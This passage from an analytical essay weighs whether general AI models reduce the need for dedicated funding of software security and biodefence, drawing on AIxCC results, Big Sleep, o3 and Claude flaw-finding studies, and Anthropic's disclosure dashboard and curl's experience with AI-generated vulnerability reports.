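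By the same algebra, the argument fails when the repair is worth its full cost to a single firm. A firm that stands to lose $200,000 will pay for the $50,000 repair itself, and everyone else will benefit for free. We should therefore expect the worst neglect where no single user has much at stake. If AI cut the cost of the repair to $50, any of the 10,000 firms would gain by paying for it alone, and the public-good problem would mostly disappear. Someone who expects prices to keep falling could therefore accept the whole argument and still see little need for grants in a few years.

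Buterin's liability proposal suggests another way to pay for defence without grants. He would make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI took it over, for instance by hacking, and used it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then gain more from better security, so more of the work would become ordinary commercial spending. The proposal would do less to protect against everyday crime, since it covers only catastrophic harm.

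Where a grant is still necessary, the money can easily go to the wrong projects. Buterin helped develop quadratic funding, which divides a common fund among projects based more on how many people support each one than on how much they donate. He reports a common criticism that this becomes a popularity contest, in which money goes to applications that people see and not to background projects with a single maintainer. A library like wolfSSL, which most of its users have never heard of, would be the kind of project to lose out. In his newer method, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and AI models extend their answers to the rest.

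Forethought's January 2026 note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests that governments could pay for helpful AI abilities in general through grants, prizes, building the systems directly, and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet. I think advance market commitments suit biodefence well, because they provide the customer it lacks and pay only if the product works.

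### Cheap analysis and expensive everything else

A middle position is that general models will make analysis cheap but not the other steps of a defence, such as installing a patch or collecting samples.

Suppose that $20,000 of the $50,000 cost of the invented repair above is for finding the flaw and $30,000 is for everything else. If AI makes finding the flaw free, the total cost falls by 40%, but the repair still costs 300 times what any of the firms would gain, so no firm's decision changes. Economists have studied this pattern in earlier technologies, which often needed costly complements before they were useful.

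Anthropic took this position about its own work in May 2026, writing that progress on software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI finds. Anthropic sells the model, so it has little reason to understate what the model can do alone, and its admission therefore carries some weight. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that Mythos Preview was finding many flaws and that almost none had a patch, but he found the data fishy and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details.

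Supporters of the byproduct view can argue that the other steps may become cheaper over time. Reproducing a flaw, judging its severity and adapting a patch are intellectual work, and models are improving at it, although a maintainer still has to trust the result. Swabbing a patient's nose or visiting a bank branch to update a router is physical work, which a better language model won't make much cheaper. The middle position is therefore stronger for biodefence than for software.

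Buterin's *d/acc* essay illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the new virus, and within a day a downloadable update lets pocket air testers recognise it. Instructions for making a vaccine take weeks. In the meantime, most people rely on filtered and ventilated air, and the outbreak ends after two months because enough of them also wear masks or stay at home when prompted by their devices. The analysis in this story is fast and probably cheap, but somebody had to develop and make the testers and install the filters before the virus appeared.

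IFP's call for proposals reflects the same division. It will consider only projects that the market won't deliver, or won't deliver quickly enough. Its biodefence examples include three projects that are not new models for analysing pathogens: disinfecting indoor air with far-UVC (a type of ultraviolet light), nasal sprays that block many infections mechanically, and a non-profit clearing house for warning signs of biological attacks, such as suspicious DNA orders.

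### Where the two sides really disagree

Both sides can accept that general models find real flaws and that companies will pay to protect their own products. They still disagree about these questions, which evidence can help to answer:

1. Did general models with simple harnesses find the important flaws of recent years, or did that take systems that somebody had built for the purpose?
2. Why do so many reported flaws remain unpatched? If the main reason is that writing and checking fixes takes too long, better models may solve it. If maintainers lack time or users don't install updates, they may not.
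3. Who pays to scan and repair open-source software now, and would they go on paying without a charitable or public reason?
4. Do repairs reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws, including users with old equipment and few staff?
5. How well do general models analyse pathogens compared with biological foundation models, which learn mainly from DNA, RNA or protein sequences?
6. Is biodefence short of analysis, or of samples, data and equipment?
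7. How long did earlier general technologies take to become useful everywhere, and did deliberate spending shorten the wait?
8. Which dedicated tools did the next general model make obsolete, and how much protection did they provide before that happened?

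## Whether general models or purpose-built systems found the flaws

General models did most of the reading and reasoning behind the best-known AI discoveries of software flaws since 2024. People helped by choosing the programs to examine, building or picking the harness, and checking what the model reported. That help was elaborate in 2024, but by early 2026 Anthropic was finding hundreds of flaws with a model that had ordinary tools and no special instructions.

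Published results seldom change the model, the harness or the amount of expert attention while holding the other two fixed, so a higher count of flaws may be due to any of the three. Developers also tend to report the number of real flaws they found more clearly than the number of false alarms someone had to reject.

### The first finds, in 2024

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with a sister agency for health research. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software with no human help during the contest. The organisers planted flaws in real programs so they would know what each system had missed. In the August 2024 semifinal, according to DARPA (2024), the systems found 22 planted flaws between them and patched 15. They also found a real bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

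That bug led Google to try SQLite too. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, had built an AI agent called Big Sleep (an agent is a model that can act through tools) and wanted to see whether it could find a more serious bug. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model, and could browse source code and run a debugger, a program for pausing and inspecting other software (Google Project Zero, 2024). Staff gathered recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, then showed the agent a change and asked it to look for related mistakes that might remain. The team chose this task because it thought the models of the time would do better with a definite starting point than with an open-ended search.

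The agent found one serious memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed on the day Google reported it, before it appeared in an official release. The team didn't say how many changes the agent had examined or how many false alarms it had raised. We know that a general model could find a serious flaw in well-tested code with this much help, but not how reliably.

The team also tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but failed after 150 hours of processor time. Earlier fuzzers had missed it partly because their set-ups left out the faulty component or used an older version of it. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for the particular program would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep was at that stage.

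### One expert and a bare model

Sean Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, without tools. Heelan, a vulnerability researcher, had been looking by hand for flaws in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had found one that he thought would make a good test, since it took some reasoning to spot but he could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes. He sent o3 the same request 100 times.

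He did much of the work that a harness would otherwise do. He sent the model only about 3,300 lines of code, covering one kind of network request and the functions it calls to a depth of three, which is as far as a reader has to go to understand the flaw. He also told the model which type of memory error to look for, and described how the module works and what an attacker might do to it.

o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms. (These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) On the same test Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw 3 times in 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Only the model changed, so this is cleaner evidence about models than most of the larger results. Chance could explain the gap between 3 and 8, though probably not the gap between 0 and 8.

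Heelan then gave o3 the code for every kind of request at once, about 12,000 lines, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But another of its reports described a similar flaw he hadn't known about, now CVE-2025-37899. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, and someone who hadn't already studied the module would have had more trouble picking out the good report. Some of o3's reports on the known flaw also showed that Heelan's proposed patch for it was incomplete.

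In July 2025, Google announced another SQLite discovery, which began with a lead from watching attackers. Google Cloud credited the find to Big Sleep and Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. Only attackers knew of the flaw, and Google said they were about to use it. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, identified the flaw as CVE-2025-6965, with a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack. The result owes a lot to dedicated work, because a customer who buys access to a general model doesn't also get a team that watches attackers.

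### The AI Cyber Challenge final

The AIxCC final in August 2025 offers the best measurements, because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were and researchers later studied every finalist's code. Seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. The figures below come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and its earlier account of the semifinal. The percentages are shares of all planted flaws.

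| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Better models probably explain part of the rise, but the teams also had another year to work, and the organisers had changed the rules. In the semifinal, systems ran in a tightly restricted environment and could submit patches only for flaws they had found themselves.

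The entrants relied heavily on commercial general models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final whose authors include a member of the winning team, reports that all seven used OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, and five also used Google's Gemini. Two teams fine-tuned open models, which means training them further on chosen examples. Only Team Atlanta, the winner, used its fine-tuned model in the contest, and only to fetch relevant code, a supporting task. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning was uncertain and costly, whereas prompting the best commercial models gave more predictable results. The AI companies had also donated credits, so entrants had little reason to look for a cheaper model.

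Zhang and colleagues tried to measure what the AI added by running an ordinary fuzzer, without AI, on the same planted flaws. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 under generous conditions, with up to six hours and 16 processor cores for each entry point that led to a flaw, and three attempts. The organisers had also deliberately made some flaws easy to find, because they wanted to test patching.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer did not. Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit to the language models, which could work out the structure of a complicated input, such as a valid PDF file, that random changes almost never produce. Fuzzing Brain's system is good evidence for this, because it combined only basic fuzzing and language models yet found several of the 22. But older methods were still effective. BugBuster used models only for supporting jobs, such as writing starting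 inputs for fuzzers, and earned the second-highest score for proving that flaws exist.

The contest was lenient about false reports. The organisers multiplied a team's score on each challenge by

$AM = 1 - (1 - r)^4$

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. A volunteer maintainer who received one wrong report for every right one would lose much more than 6% of the time spent on them. Theori, a security company, used an aggressive strategy and lost 16.3 points to this rule, which dropped it from second place to third. Accuracy on patches also varied a lot, from 83.8% for Team Atlanta and 79.2% for the runner-up, the security firm Trail of Bits, down to 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for Fuzzing Brain.

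DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, where a task could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together. The seven systems together spent $359,000 during the final, only $82,000 of it on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Trail of Bits (2025) reported spending $181 per point, or roughly $40,000 for its 219 points. These running costs leave out two years of development and prizes that DARPA had put at $29.5 million in total, so the systems cost far more to create than to run.

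The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when the final ended, including one that the maintainers had independently found and fixed. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in 10 projects. DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software, and they had found 83 flaws by the time the programme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

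### Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox

Anthropic had announced a much larger number the month before, more than 500 high-severity flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, had found in open-source software. The model worked in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). It had Python, debuggers and fuzzers, but no specific instructions or specialised knowledge, according to Axios's *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic built no custom harness and was looking for memory errors, according to SC Media's trade-press report *Anthropic* (2026).

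This is the best evidence so far that finding flaws no longer takes a dedicated tool. But the model still had a harness in the broad sense, and its fuzzers and debuggers came from many years of security work that Anthropic could use for free. People checked every flaw before Anthropic counted it, so the 500 doesn't show how many candidate findings they rejected. Memory errors also suit this method, because they often crash a program and a model can see whether its test input caused a crash.

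*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic chose the Firefox browser as a harder target because it is complex and among the best-tested open-source projects. The researchers first gave Opus 4.6 old versions of the browser, and it reproduced a high percentage of the flaws that people had found in them. Because its training data might have included those flaws, they then moved on to the current version. They started with the JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites, because a model can analyse it separately from the rest. The model reported a memory error after 20 minutes, and three Anthropic researchers confirmed it.

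Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 covered nearly 6,000 source files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. About four in five reports weren't security flaws, although many were still bugs. After seeing the first few reports, a Mozilla researcher had encouraged Anthropic to send every crash without checking each one, an offer that only a project with paid security staff is likely to make.

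Mozilla later tested Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic described this as over ten times the number found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, which fits the 22 flaws from the earlier project. The newer model probably accounts for a large share of the increase, but the comparison doesn't show how large, because the two searches differed in other ways. Anthropic ran the first and Mozilla's staff ran the second, and Anthropic gives no figures for how much time or computing each used. Mozilla may also have counted flaws differently. On the other hand, Mythos Preview was searching code from which the easier flaws had already been removed.

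In Anthropic's own work with Mythos Preview, one flaw emerged from roughly 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. The model was better at finding real flaws than at judging their severity. People who checked findings it had rated high or critical agreed with that rating in only 62.4% of cases.

### What pointing a model at the right code gives away

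AISLE, a security company, claimed in 2026 that small open models can reproduce much of the same analysis when someone points them to the right code. If so, a frontier model adds less than these results suggest, and most of the value comes from the person or system that selects the code.

Someone who selects a piece of code because it contains a known flaw tells the model that there is something to find, which isn't true of most code. Suppose a program consists of N pieces, of which K contain a flaw. The model reports a real flaw with probability s when it reads a flawed piece, and raises a false alarm with probability f when it reads a clean one. The expected number of false alarms for each real finding is then

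$\frac{(N - K)\,f}{K\,s}$

Heelan's first test suggests rough values of 0.08 for s and 0.28 for f. On the code he had selected, o3 produced 3.5 false alarms for each real finding. In a program with 1,000 such pieces, 5 of them flawed, the same rates would produce about 700 false alarms for each real finding, even though the model's skill at recognising the flaw is the same. The real figure could be lower, since Heelan measured false alarms on code that did contain a flaw, and clean code may cause fewer. Newer models also do much better. But a test on selected code alone doesn't show how a small model would perform on the other 995 pieces.

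Pointing a model at particular code also limits how much it has to read. When Heelan increased the code from 3,300 lines to 12,000, o3 found the known flaw in 1 run in 100 instead of 8. The AIxCC final showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Some of its challenges gave the system a recent code change and required it to look for a flaw introduced by that change. The changes that contained planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines. These challenges held 30 of the 63 planted flaws, but 15 of the 22 that the contest systems found and the fuzzer missed.

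AISLE's claim can still be useful in practice, because software can do some of the work of choosing which code a model examines. Carlini's script at Anthropic went through a project one file at a time. Heelan selected his code in a way that a program could repeat for every kind of request, although he set the depth at three because he knew where the flaw was. A project can also scan each change as programmers submit it, which limits the search to new code, and a small, cheap model might do that job well.

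Old code is harder to search. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-handling program. The flaw dated from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 had exposed it. Nobody could have pointed a model at it without already knowing it was there. A small model could still search the whole program if the harness tested each report automatically. In the invented example, a check that removed 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real findings would leave about 7 false alarms for each real flaw. Such checks work best for flaws that cause crashes, and are harder to build for flaws that don't, like the one in wolfSSL.

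### What tuning for security adds

OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber allows a fairly direct comparison between a general model and a specialised version of it. OpenAI published scores for both on three benchmarks in June 2026. The last column divides the tuned model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the general model's, because a gain of a few points means more when a score is already high.

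| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% | 1.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find a flaw in a complex target and prove it | 63.1% | 69.8% | 1.4 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% | 1.9 |

Tuning did little to help models reproduce flaws, and about as little to help them find flaws, which is what defenders need most. Opus 4.6 was much weaker at exploiting flaws than at finding them. When Anthropic asked it to turn the Firefox flaws into attacks, it succeeded with only two of them in several hundred attempts, even with some of the browser's protections removed.

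OpenAI doesn't say how it trained the tuned model or on what data. It designed the first preview mainly to refuse fewer legitimate requests, and refusing to write an exploit scores the same as trying and failing. OpenAI doesn't report how many of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals, so 1.9 is better read as an upper limit on what security training added to exploit writing.

OpenAI recommends that most defenders use GPT-5.5 with verified access to security features. It reserves the tuned version for people whose authorised work needs more.

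General models can also write exploits well without a tuned variant. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the strongest performer on ExploitGym, but OpenAI published the tuned model's score a month later, so the report doesn't show which model is better.

### What the harness and the expert still add

In one test, Zhang and colleagues compared a general harness with a security harness on the same model. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 63 planted flaws from the AIxCC final, with an input that triggers each flaw, and asked for patches. The model worked first through Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and then through a Team Atlanta patching agent with prompts written for security repairs. Claude Code patched 33 flaws correctly at a total cost of about $120, and the security agent patched 31 correctly for about $222.

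Neither Claude Code nor the security agent was reliable. Two reviewers examined the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the security agent's 57. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without correcting the mistake that caused it.

The security agent was very simple, so this test doesn't rule out large gains from a more sophisticated harness. The full contest systems patched 43 flaws, including 16 that neither of the two simple tools could. Their task was harder because they had to find the flaws first, but they also used several models and made many more attempts. Together, they failed to patch nine flaws that at least one of the simple tools had patched. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of those failures to missing inputs, overloaded schedules and crashes.

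Reliability decided much of the contest. The systems that came second and third stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases, while Team Atlanta's kept running and won by a wide margin. A system with 53 components came fifth, behind Fuzzing Brain's simpler system, more than 90% of which was written by AI. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Making a system reliable is ordinary engineering, and it may be some of the easiest work for a general product to take over, because a company that sells a coding tool to millions of programmers has to make it reliable anyway.

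General models can now also build parts of the harness. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes a test on zlib, a compression library reviewed so often that little remains to find by reading the code. The firm named the class of bug it wanted and left the method to the model. Earlier models given the same goal tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious. GPT-5.5-Cyber instead wrote fuzzing programs for a dozen parts of the library and produced several findings, which the firm is now disclosing to the maintainers. Trail of Bits thinks this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. This is one promising example, and the firm, which is working with OpenAI on a programme to repair open-source software, has not yet published a count.

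If that result holds up, money for building fuzzing tools will soon buy less than it used to. The expert's contribution seems likely to keep its value longer. Trail of Bits attributes much of the success to a strict definition of a reportable bug. Early in the test, the model found a real crash that could only happen if another program used zlib in an extremely unlikely way, so it recorded the crash as unreachable. The firm expects an agent without such rules to produce "mountains of noise with high confidence". Writing the rules takes someone who knows how other programs use the library, usually a maintainer or an experienced auditor.

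## Why most reported flaws remain unpatched

Anthropic's models produce suspected flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. As of 2 November 2026, the company had listed 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629. Most of these flaws were still waiting in Anthropic's own process, so maintainers had not seen them.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks findings through several stages. Six outside security firms triage some of the candidates, and those they judge real count as confirmed. Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged once the maintainer responds, and as patched once a fix follows.

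| Step | Findings before | Findings after | Did not get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firms review a candidate | 37,966 | 6,376 | 83% |
| The firms confirm that it is real | 6,376 | 6,009 | 6% |
| A confirmed flaw goes to the maintainers | 6,009 | 1,862 | 69% |
| Maintainers acknowledge a report | 5,087 | 3,635 | 29% |
| Maintainers release a patch | 5,087 | 629 | 88% |

The 5,087 reports exceed the 1,862 in the row above because Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 findings that no outside firm had checked, in some cases at the maintainers' request. According to the dashboard, these may include false alarms.

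The firms rejected only 367 of the findings they reviewed, so the large drop at the first step is mainly candidates still waiting for review. About 28,000 candidates had neither had an outside review nor reached a maintainer. Another 4,147 had passed review but had not been sent to maintainers, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. Some of those may never need a report, because the confirmed total includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

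Maintainers can only be responsible for the last two rows. They had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Anthropic published its first count on 22 May, 164 days before the later one, and Coopersmith (2026) forwarded it to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Comparing the two counts shows how fast each stage is moving.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
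|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 unpatched flaws, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports. This estimate overstates the work, since some of the reports are false alarms and others describe bugs that don't affect security.

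### Why VulnCheck counted 217

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, drew a harsher conclusion. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counted just 217 fixes for the 37,966 findings, with only 15 new fixes since September. He called the result "a staggering failure".

Garrity's 217 and Anthropic's 629 come from different parts of the same website. The 629 is the dashboard's total. Garrity counted the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, which has one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered those details.

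In September, Garrity (2026) noticed the mismatch between the 421 patches on the dashboard and the 202 in the ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that people hadn't reviewed it enough. KIberblick, a German technology site that runs its own small scanning service, also published an article, *Glasswing* (2026), which treats the 217 as a subset of the 629.

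Slow publication is a more likely cause than careless compilation, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Anthropic hides the name of the affected project until a finding's disclosure window closes. Garrity said in September that the 202 fixed entries covered 113 projects, so those entries must already have been public. The ledger seems to mark a flaw as fixed only when Anthropic publishes the details, which under its policy at the time was about 45 days after a patch.

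The 45-day wait can't account for the whole gap. In September there were 219 flaws that Anthropic counted as patched but had not marked as fixed. Most should have passed the 45 days by November, yet the ledger gained only 15 fixes. Anthropic seems to be behind on its publishing, and Garrity is right that the records don't match. But his claim that fixes have stalled is probably wrong, because the dashboard total rose by 208 over the same period.

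Dividing the number of fixes by all 37,966 findings is unfair to the programme, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. A better measure is the share of reported flaws that were fixed, which is still low at 629 of 5,087, or about 12%.

### Duplicates and severity

Garrity's doubts about the quality of the findings are better supported. The ledger contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, together almost ten times the number marked fixed. He asked how the confirmed share could have risen to 94.2% at the same time.

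Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity Magazine's (2026) request for comment on his report, but the dashboard explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. This is because the figure reflects the firms' judgement, and Anthropic learns the maintainers' view only later. The figure also covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed. It shows that the model rarely reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but a maintainer also needs to know whether the flaw is new and whether it matters.

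Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings. Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates on 2 November, which lowered three of its totals. Its count of unchecked reports sent to maintainers fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 on the November dashboard. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates, so perhaps a third of the unchecked reports described a bug that Anthropic had already found. Maintainers have to spend time on each duplicate, if only to recognise it.

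Claude also tends to overrate severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. If half of the reports marked urgent turn out not to be, a project's maintainers have good reason to put the next one aside.

### Anthropic's reasons for the low count

In May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, Anthropic gave three reasons:

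- It was early in the 90-day disclosure period.
- The count missed some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without an announcement and Anthropic then has to search for the fix with Claude.
- Maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to design patches.

The 90-day period no longer explains why the early reports remain unpatched, because it ended by 20 August for every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November had gone to those first 1,596 reports, about 60% of them would still have had no patch, unless Anthropic has since removed many of them as duplicates. The explanation still applies to newer reports. More than half of the reported flaws in the November ledger were not in it when Garrity counted in September, though some may have been reported before then because Anthropic updates the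 ledger in batches.

Some patches are probably missing from the count, but nobody knows how many. There is better evidence that maintainers are overloaded. They hadn't answered 29% of the reports by November, and Anthropic was holding serious reports that had passed the 90-day deadline.

Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only include flaws that had been patched, about one in seven of those reported at the time, so flaws that maintainers never fix don't raise it.

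Anthropic has since decided to cut the 90 days it gives maintainers to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). Anthropic reasons that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time, and that models now help to write fixes. There is evidence for the first point. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in one OpenSSL case AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

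Maintainers would probably struggle to meet a 30-day deadline, because it may raise a flaw's priority but doesn't give them more working hours. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* offers a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, and a suggested patch where Anthropic's tools can produce one.

### What happened at curl

The best public account of receiving flaw reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for almost thirty years. Curl is a tool and code library that billions of devices use to transfer data.

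Early AI reports were mostly a nuisance. A language model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a maintainer may need hours to discover this. At the start of 2026 Stenberg was still complaining about "shitty reports", according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. At the end of January, curl closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. A bounty gives people a reason to submit anything a model produces, since a wrong report has almost no downside for them. The project also moved its security reports to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg calls this a mistake. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, its earlier platform, but did not bring back the payments.

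Good reports kept coming without a reward. In March Stenberg noted that no reporter had questioned the missing reward since the project made its position clear. By April, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. The reports were of high quality, and most had been written with AI. But many described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, and only one of that week's seven proved to be a vulnerability.

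Mythos Preview's first scan of curl gave a similar result. It produced five findings described as confirmed, but after hours of checking, the curl team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026).

In October curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans a project regularly and sends the results without human review. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg entered them one at a time over several days, to soften the effect on his team. In Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* the final verdicts were:

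| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Garrity's article and Infosecurity Magazine used an interim count of 34 cases, some still pending, in which 19 were judged not to be vulnerabilities and six were judged to be. The final result shows that the scanner was worse at finding vulnerabilities than the interim count suggested but better at finding bugs, since 41 of its 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs had made up about 43% of the security reports curl received earlier in the year. The scanner's share was higher, partly because curl has raised its threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

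The reports still created a lot of work. Stenberg found them far too long, and eleven of the bugs remained unfixed when he wrote. He is considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings continue to be this trivial.

The same result may be a hopeful sign. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity and one as medium, after a year in which curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities. A well-run project may be able to fix its serious flaws faster than models find new ones, leaving only trivial reports, roughly as the Hacker News commenter stavros described. One scan can't establish this, though. Only weeks earlier, curl had brought a release forward because of one significant flaw, and that version fixed 21 other vulnerabilities too.

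Other projects have had better experiences with the scanner. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anthropic had security testers check 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. They accepted 85, found that 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and rejected one. These results don't conflict with curl's, because the testers checked findings that the scanner had rated as serious, and curl received almost none of those.

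### Owners and visiting engineers

Patching goes much faster when the people who receive a finding own the code. Business customers patched 2,100 flaws in Claude Security's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers patched 3.2 a day of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't say how many customers took part, how serious the flaws were, or how many findings the customers ignored. But an organisation that owns the software can skip several steps. A bank scanning its own software doesn't have to report the flaw to a stranger, wait for a reply or agree on a publication date. It can also change the code without worrying about thousands of unknown programs that depend on the old behaviour, and it pays the programmers who make the fix.

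Outside engineers can make up for some of this. In Patch the Planet, the repair programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, security engineers help fix flaws as well as report them. Its first week produced 64 pull requests (proposed code changes that a maintainer can accept) across 19 projects. That is about three per project, which a small team can handle.

The quickest fixes came from a project's own maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections. One flaw let the library use login credentials to answer a request from the wrong site. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Clear reports and available maintainers were enough, though Trail of Bits naturally chose an example in which the team responded well.

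KIberblick says its service has reported 120 findings to 15 projects and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is about eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's average of seven and a half. KIberblick attributes its fix rate to verifying every finding and attaching a demonstration before a maintainer sees it. The sample is small and the company is describing its own work, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that careful preparation helps.

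### How often AI-written patches are right

If maintainers lack time to write fixes, the model could send a fix with the report. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* passed on another blogger's question about why disclosures don't include a patch. Anthropic does include one when it can, so the benefit depends on how often the patch is correct.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. Accuracy varied widely between teams in the AIxCC final. In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers looked at patches that had passed every automatic check and accepted 62% of Claude Code's and 54% of a security agent's. Worryingly, only human review caught the bad patches. Both tools used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably do better.

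In Stenberg's more recent experience in November 2026, a few of the patches attached to the curl reports were almost exactly what the project needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. The one completely wrong report had its facts reversed, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

Repairs can go wrong even when skilled people work on them with a model. Anthropic reported a weakness in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, and supplied patches. The program processed certain keys before checking whether the administrator allowed that type of key. OpenSSH 10.5 moved the check earlier. Claude then found two ways around it, and closing them took more work and another release, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without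 warning* (2026). The model helped by continuing to attack the repair, which a maintainer with no spare time may not do.

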